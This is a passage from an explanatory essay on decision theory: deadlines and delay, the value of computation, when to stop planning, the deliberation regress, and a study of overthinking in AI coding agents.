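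A deadline has this effect only if the agent can tell that it is getting closer. *An anticipated surprise-hazard framework for risky intertemporal choices* (2025) considers deadlines at unknown dates. If a deadline that hasn't yet arrived has the same chance of arriving each day, the comparison between starting and delaying never changes. Suppose a day off is worth 2, missing the deadline means a loss of 100, and each day has a 1% chance of being the last. Another day off gains 2 for an expected loss of 1, on day 200 as on day 1, so the agent keeps delaying until the deadline passes.

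Sharing the task changes when agents work and how much they do. In a labour game, it is irrational to do one unit and then let the task fail, so when an agent does its first unit, the others can infer that it is committed to finishing. Suppose two agents with a capacity of 12 face 10 units of work. When ten steps remain, each is willing to do all the work alone, so both do one unit. Each now knows that the other is committed, and eight units remain, or four each. They idle until four steps are left and then work to the end. Each has done five units instead of ten, and the group still finishes on the last step.

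The result is worse for agents with less capacity. Schiavone and colleagues prove that, under their rules, only agents able to do the whole task alone ever contribute. Two agents with a capacity of 6 would both rather do five units than fail, but neither starts, because the first unit would be wasted if the other didn't join in. Their result seems too strong as a claim about rational agents in general. If each expects the other to work through the last five steps, neither gains by staying idle, so cooperation is also an equilibrium. The proof excludes this equilibrium because these agents rely only on others who have already begun to work.

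Schiavone and colleagues suggest making agents optimistic, so that an agent starts if enough others could still join in to finish the task. They tested this on four agents trained by reinforcement learning, with capacities of 12, 12, 6 and 2, on tasks that took 10 to 12 units of work. Without any intervention, the two strongest agents each did about half the work and the others did very little. Cutting the penalty for each agent's first unit of work by 90% led the weaker agents to contribute about one unit each per game. Showing every agent the others' penalties also made the weaker ones contribute more, but the group failed more often, perhaps because each agent waited for the others to do the work.

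In all three versions, the groups that finished tended to do so close to the deadline. But the time limits left only two to four spare steps, so the experiments don't show whether trained agents would also idle through a long wait.

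## When to stop planning and act

The landowner improved her decision by waiting for a survey. An agent can also improve a decision by thinking longer about what it already knows. Standard expected utility theory cannot account for this, because it assumes that an agent knows everything that follows from its beliefs. Leonard Savage raised the problem in 1967 using the example of a person who has to bet on a remote digit of π. She would have to calculate the digit to comply with the theory, even if the calculation cost more than the prize was worth.

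In *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, Lipman (1991) treats anything the agent hasn't yet worked out as uncertain. Suppose an agent can take either $100 or a payment that is $0 if a certain 500-digit number is prime and $200 if it isn't. The digits determine which option is better, but if the agent hasn't done the calculation and thinks the two cases equally likely, each option is worth $100 to it. If it does the calculation before choosing, it can expect $150. The calculation is therefore worth doing if it costs less than $50, and the same would be true of a survey that gave the agent the same information.

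### The value of a computation

The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald turned this idea into a general theory around 1990. The value of a computation is the expected improvement in the act the agent finally chooses, minus the loss from the time used. If the agent would then do more computations, the gains and losses from those count too. In *Learning to select computations*, Callaway, Gul and colleagues (2017) write that the agent should always do the computation with the highest value, and act once no computation has a positive value.

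Suppose a plan's quality after t minutes of work is 100(1 − 2^−t), and each minute costs 4.

| Minutes of planning | Quality of the plan | Gain from the last minute | Quality minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 46 |
| 2 | 75 | 25 | 67 |
| 3 | 87.5 | 12.5 | 75.5 |
| 4 | 93.75 | 6.25 | 77.75 |
| 5 | 96.9 | 3.1 | 76.9 |

The agent should stop planning after four minutes, because a fifth minute would add about 3.1 and subtract 4. If each minute subtracted only 1, it should plan for six minutes, and if each subtracted more than 50, it should act without planning. The plan's quality follows the same curve as the capped button's reward, so if planning subtracted nothing, there would be no best time to stop.

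### Looking one step ahead

In this example, the agent can find the best stopping time by comparing what it would gain and lose from one more minute of planning. Under this one-step rule, the agent stops when no single further computation would gain more than it loses. In *Selecting Computations*, Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012) prove two facts about when the rule is reliable.

Under this rule, an agent keeps thinking only when doing one more computation and then acting would leave it better off, on average, than acting now. The rule therefore never makes an agent think for too long.

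When the rule calls for stopping, the agent should stop if the rule would also call for it in every situation that further thinking could lead to. Each further computation would then, on average, lose more than it gained, so a series of them would lose too. The planning example meets this condition because the gains keep shrinking and never rise above 4 again.

When the condition fails, the rule can make an agent stop too early. Callaway and colleagues imagine an emergency manager who simulates an approaching tornado to decide whether to evacuate a city. Suppose the loss is 10 for evacuating, 100 for leaving people in a city that the tornado hits, and 1 for each simulation. The chance of a hit is 40%, and each simulation independently has an 80% chance of being right.

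| Results so far | Chance of a hit | Best decision | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | Evacuate | 10 |
| One simulation predicts a miss | 14.3% | Evacuate | 10 |
| Two simulations predict a miss | 4% | Don't evacuate | 4 |

A single simulation can't change her decision, so under the one-step rule she would evacuate at once. But there is a 40% chance that two simulations would both predict a miss, which would leave her 6 better off, an average gain of 2.4. Running the simulations would use up only 1.56 of that on average, since she can skip the second if the first predicts a hit. Planning for two therefore leaves her 0.84 better off on average.

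The biased coin from the discussion of free information has the same feature. A second toss alone doesn't improve the guess, because it can at most produce a tie, but a second and third together do. If tosses cost anything, an agent following the one-step rule will guess after the first.

Callaway and colleagues measured how much this matters in a similar task, in which an agent predicted which of two outcomes would occur, such as whether a share price would rise or fall. Each step of thought produced one piece of unreliable evidence, and the agent could take up to 29 steps. The researchers compared the one-step rule with a rule that a program had learned from practice. The learned rule earned between 7% and 36% more at every penalty per step for which the best policy took more than one step.

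The one-step rule can still be useful. In *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, Russell and Wefald show that its central assumption is "untenable in general", but they used the rule in a program for the board game Othello. The program soundly beat one that used alpha-beta search, a standard method, while examining significantly fewer positions.

### How much thinking can be worthwhile

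Hay and colleagues treat thinking as a decision problem of its own. At each point, the agent either does another computation or acts on what it has found so far. They prove that the best policy's expected number of computations is at most

(the value of perfect information) / (the cost of one computation).

If perfect knowledge would raise the value of a decision by 100 and each minute of thought lowers that value by 4, the agent should think for at most 25 minutes on average. So the best policy eventually stops, with probability 1.

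There may still be no fixed limit on how long an agent should deliberate. Suppose one option succeeds half the time, and another succeeds either a third or two thirds of the time, with equal probability. The agent can simulate the second option as often as it likes, but each simulation slightly reduces its utility. If that reduction is a suitable size, the agent should continue until successes and failures differ by two. Whenever they are equal, it is back in the situation it started in and makes the same choice again, as the button agent does after every wait. It may lose more utility by simulating than it could gain from a better decision. But unlike the button agent, it has a chance of leaving this situation. Each pair of simulations has the same chance of ending the process, so long runs become exponentially unlikely.

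Other problems do have a fixed limit on the number of simulations. If the second option's success rate is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%, each simulation moves the estimate less than the one before. If each simulation subtracts 0.01 from the total reward and a success adds 1, Hay and colleagues' upper bound is 22 simulations.

An agent also has to choose what to think about, and the best choice can depend on options it isn't examining. In an example from the same paper, option A is worth −1.5 or 1.5 and option B is worth 0.25 or 1.75, with equal chances. The agent can run a computation that reveals the exact value of either option but lowers the agent's payoff by 0.2. If these are the only options, the agent should examine A, which might turn out to be better than B's average of 1. If there is also an option that is certain to be worth 1, the agent should examine B first, because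 it can take the certain 1 if B turns out to be worth only 0.25.

Finding the exact best sequence of computations is usually too hard, so Hay and colleagues propose a "blinkered" policy as a compromise. It looks ahead any number of computations, as long as they are all about the same option. In a test with 25 options, this policy did significantly better than the one-step rule, which quickly reached a point where no single computation could change its choice.

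They also modified a strong Go program to estimate, before each move, the value of simulating more games, and to stop when the estimate fell below a threshold. On a small board, with 10,000 simulated games available per move, this version won 64% of its games against the program's usual method. Hay, in *Principles of Metalevel Control*, later used reinforcement learning to train a program to choose simulations in the board game Hex. The trained program beat the same usual method when only a few computations were available.

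### Programs that can stop at any moment

Stopping early is useful only if the agent has something to act on when it stops. Some programs produce nothing until they finish, but anytime algorithms quickly find a rough answer and then improve it. A route planner of this kind always has a complete route ready, so its user can interrupt it whenever further improvement isn't worth the wait.

A designer can set the stopping time in advance from the program's average performance, or add a monitor that tracks how the answer is improving. Suppose half of all problems are easy and half are hard. Each minute of planning closes three quarters of the gap between the current plan and a perfect one on easy problems, but only a quarter on hard ones. As before, a perfect plan is worth 100 and each minute of planning subtracts 4.

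| Stopping rule | Net result on easy problems | Net result on hard problems | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always stop after 5 minutes, the best fixed time | 79.9 | 56.3 | 68.1 |
| Watch the first minute, then stop after 3 minutes if easy and 7 if hard | 86.4 | 58.7 | 72.5 |

Monitoring can distinguish the two kinds after one minute, when the plan's quality is either 75 or 25. This raises the average result by about 4.5, so monitoring is worthwhile only if its overhead is less than that.

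### Close choices

The physicist Edward Fredkin noticed that people may find it hardest to choose between options that are almost equally good, even though these choices matter least. This is known as Fredkin's paradox. An agent that thinks until it is sure will therefore spend most of its time on its least important decisions.

Suppose one option succeeds 51% of the time and another 49%, but the agent doesn't know which is which. It would need thousands of simulations to tell them apart reliably. If a success is worth 1, choosing at random loses only 0.01 on average relative to choosing the better option. If each simulation subtracts 0.001 from the payoff, Hay and colleagues' bound allows no more than ten on average, so the agent might as well choose at random. If the difference between the options were half as large, the agent would need about four times as many simulations to find the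 better one, and would gain half as much from finding it.

This doesn't apply to every choice that looks evenly balanced. In the earlier example, where the second option's success rate was either a third or two thirds, the two options also looked equally good, but one was definitely better by a sixth. Simulations were worth running there because the difference was large and the agent didn't know which option was better. With the 51% and 49% options, the agent already knows that the difference is small.

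People often don't know at the start how much planning a decision is worth, but they can learn this as they plan. If an hour of careful comparison hasn't shown which of two job offers is better, the offers are probably close, and a second hour is worth less than the first was expected to be.

### Deciding how long to decide

The natural response to Fredkin's paradox is to spend less time on decisions that matter less. But working out how much a decision matters, and how much thought it deserves, also takes time. *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality* (Thorstad, 2022) illustrates the regress with someone deciding how much to save for retirement. She could pick an amount, or first choose a method for picking one. She could also think about how to choose the method, and then about how to think about that. Each new level seems to improve on the last for the same reason, so there is no obvious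 place to stop.

If she had to finish each higher level before starting the one below, she would never save anything. She would again be putting off her decision indefinitely, this time by thinking about it instead of leaving it to a later self.

Lipman's paper addresses a version of this regress that troubles economists. They often explain imperfect choices by saying that better ones take too much effort to find, and then assume that people use the best possible method of choosing. It seems inconsistent to assume that people who can't find the best act can find the best method.

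Lipman starts with a set of acts and adds every way the agent could think about which act to take. The agent may be unsure how well these ways of thinking work, so Lipman adds every way of thinking about them, and so on. Even infinitely many levels may not include everything. For example, a procedure that investigates a question from the first level, then one from the second, and so on without limit belongs to no particular level. Lipman therefore adds a level above all the numbered ones and continues from there, using the ordinals that logicians use to extend sequences of theories. He proves that the process eventually reaches a stage where nothing new appears, as long as no single computation can reveal too much.

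At that stage, the model contains all the agent's options, including every way of thinking about them. Lipman assumes that the agent takes whichever option seems best to it. The economist uses the levels to describe the agent's situation, and the agent doesn't work through them itself. Lipman's theorem therefore removes the inconsistency in the economist's model but gives the agent no method for deciding when to stop. The option that seems best may also be a poor one, since Lipman allows the agent to be badly mistaken about its options.

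Thorstad doubts that such models describe the problems people actually face. Each extra level takes much more effort to think about, while the benefits soon shrink, so people rarely consider more than a few levels. He also cites Mongin's *Does Optimization Imply Rationality?*, which discusses a different way of resolving the regress. In that model, a solution exists only if the agent's way of deliberating leads to the same act whatever the facts are, which would make the deliberation pointless.

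### Rules that end the regress

In practice, an agent can stop the regress by following a rule that it doesn't deliberate about. The simplest rule is to plan for a fixed time. If the agent in the planning example always plans for three minutes, it gets 75.5, only 2.25 less than the best possible result. If it took an extra minute to calculate the best stopping time, it would lose 4 from that best result and end up with 73.75. So the agent does better to follow its habit, and has even less reason to think about whether the calculation is worthwhile. With a habit of planning for ten minutes, it would get only 59.9, and the same calculation would easily be worthwhile.

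A fixed time budget for planning works well for similar decisions, and it guarantees that planning ends, just as a limit on the number of waits guarantees that the button agent presses. It works less well when decisions differ, because three minutes may be far too long for choosing a sandwich and far too short for choosing a house.

A learned rule can adapt to the situation without much thought at the time. The benefit of a computation usually lies between the benefit of acting right after that one computation and the benefit of perfect information, both of which are easier to estimate. Callaway and colleagues' program learns from practice how much weight to give each estimate and how heavily to penalize further thinking. In the share price task, it never fell more than 5.2% short of the best possible policy.

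Learning the rule also takes computation. The program practiced for 500 rounds of 2,500 simulated decisions each, and somebody had to decide that this was enough. But the program can use the rule for any number of later decisions, so the training computation per decision becomes small. The main risk is that the rule will work badly on decisions unlike those in its training.

The philosopher Jon Elster proposed satisficing instead. At some level, the agent decides to stop deliberating and takes an option that is good enough. Thorstad objects that this doesn't explain why it is rational to stop at that level. Acting without further thought doesn't guarantee a satisfactory result, and a satisficer still has to decide what counts as good enough and in which order to consider the options. She can deliberate about both, so the regress continues.

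Thorstad proposes judging an act separately from the deliberation that led to it. An act is rational if no other act has higher expected utility, and a way of deliberating is rational if no other way does better, taking into account the time and effort each requires. A rational way of deliberating can therefore lead to an irrational act. In Thorstad's example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many intelligent people quickly answer that the ball costs 10 cents, although the right answer is 5. They are wrong to accept that answer, but it may be reasonable not to check it, since checking every quick answer would waste a lot of time.

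On this view, stopping after four minutes in the planning example is rational because that is the best time to stop, whether or not the agent has worked that out. The regress arose from requiring every rational choice to come from a further rational choice, and this view drops that requirement. The view doesn't explain how to recognise the right moment, so the agent still needs a budget or a learned rule.

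### Why hard choices may lead to late starts

Thinking about how much effort a task deserves may also lead people to put it off. In *Modeling procrastination as rational metareasoning about task effort*, Jagga, Srinivasan and Srivastava describe a task as a series of ten small decisions. For each one, the person gathers evidence until she has enough to choose. If she demands more evidence, she makes fewer mistakes but takes longer.

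When the evidence is weak, extra time helps little. In one simulation, doubling the time spent on a task with weak evidence reduced the error rate only from 40% to 35%. With strong evidence, spending 25% more time cut the error rate by more than half. It can therefore be rational to decide quickly, on little evidence, when the choice is hard.

In the model, people also demand less evidence as a deadline approaches. Someone who expects a task to involve hard choices puts it off until urgency has lowered her standard of evidence to the level she thinks the task deserves. She does worse because she starts late. Present bias explains the late start but not why the work is worse.

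Jagga and colleagues tested the idea on 36 students, who searched grids of hidden rewards for the largest one. The grids came in two sizes, and the rewards near each square gave clear clues about where to go next in some grids and weak clues in others. After each search, the students rated how likely they would be to procrastinate on such a task. The statistical evidence that weak clues raised these ratings was overwhelming, but the evidence for an effect of grid size was much weaker. Students who stopped to think more often in their second search of a given type than in their first also tended to give the second a higher procrastination rating.

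These ratings measure what students expected to do rather than what they did. The model also assumes that the person already knows the right standard of evidence for the task. If she knows that a low standard is best, she could apply it on the first day and finish early. She waits only because, in the model, only urgency can lower her standard. The model therefore supports deciding quickly, but not starting late.

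### Software agents that think instead of acting

*The Danger of Overthinking* (Cuadron, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured excessive planning in AI systems that fix real software problems. These systems can either reason about what a change would do or make the change and run a test. The study covered 19 language models and roughly 4,000 attempts. Another language model, which wasn't told whether an attempt had succeeded, gave each one an overthinking score from 0 to 10 based on how much the system relied on its own reasoning instead of feedback. Models trained to reason at length averaged 3.5, compared with 2.2 for the others, and models with higher scores solved fewer problems. OpenAI's o1 solved 29.1% of the problems for a total of $1,400 when set to reason at length, and 21.0% for $400 when set to reason briefly. Running the brief version twice and keeping the attempt with the lower overthinking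 score solved 27.3% for $800.

This is a correlation, and the causation may run the other way, since a system stuck on a hard problem may fall back on its own reasoning. Four experts checked the scoring, but on only 20 attempts. The score also measures more than excessive planning, because it counts taking several actions without waiting for results and giving up too soon. And o1 averaged a lower score when set to reason at length (2.4) than when set to reason briefly (2.8). So the study is better evidence that systems do badly when they neglect feedback than that they do badly when they think for too long.
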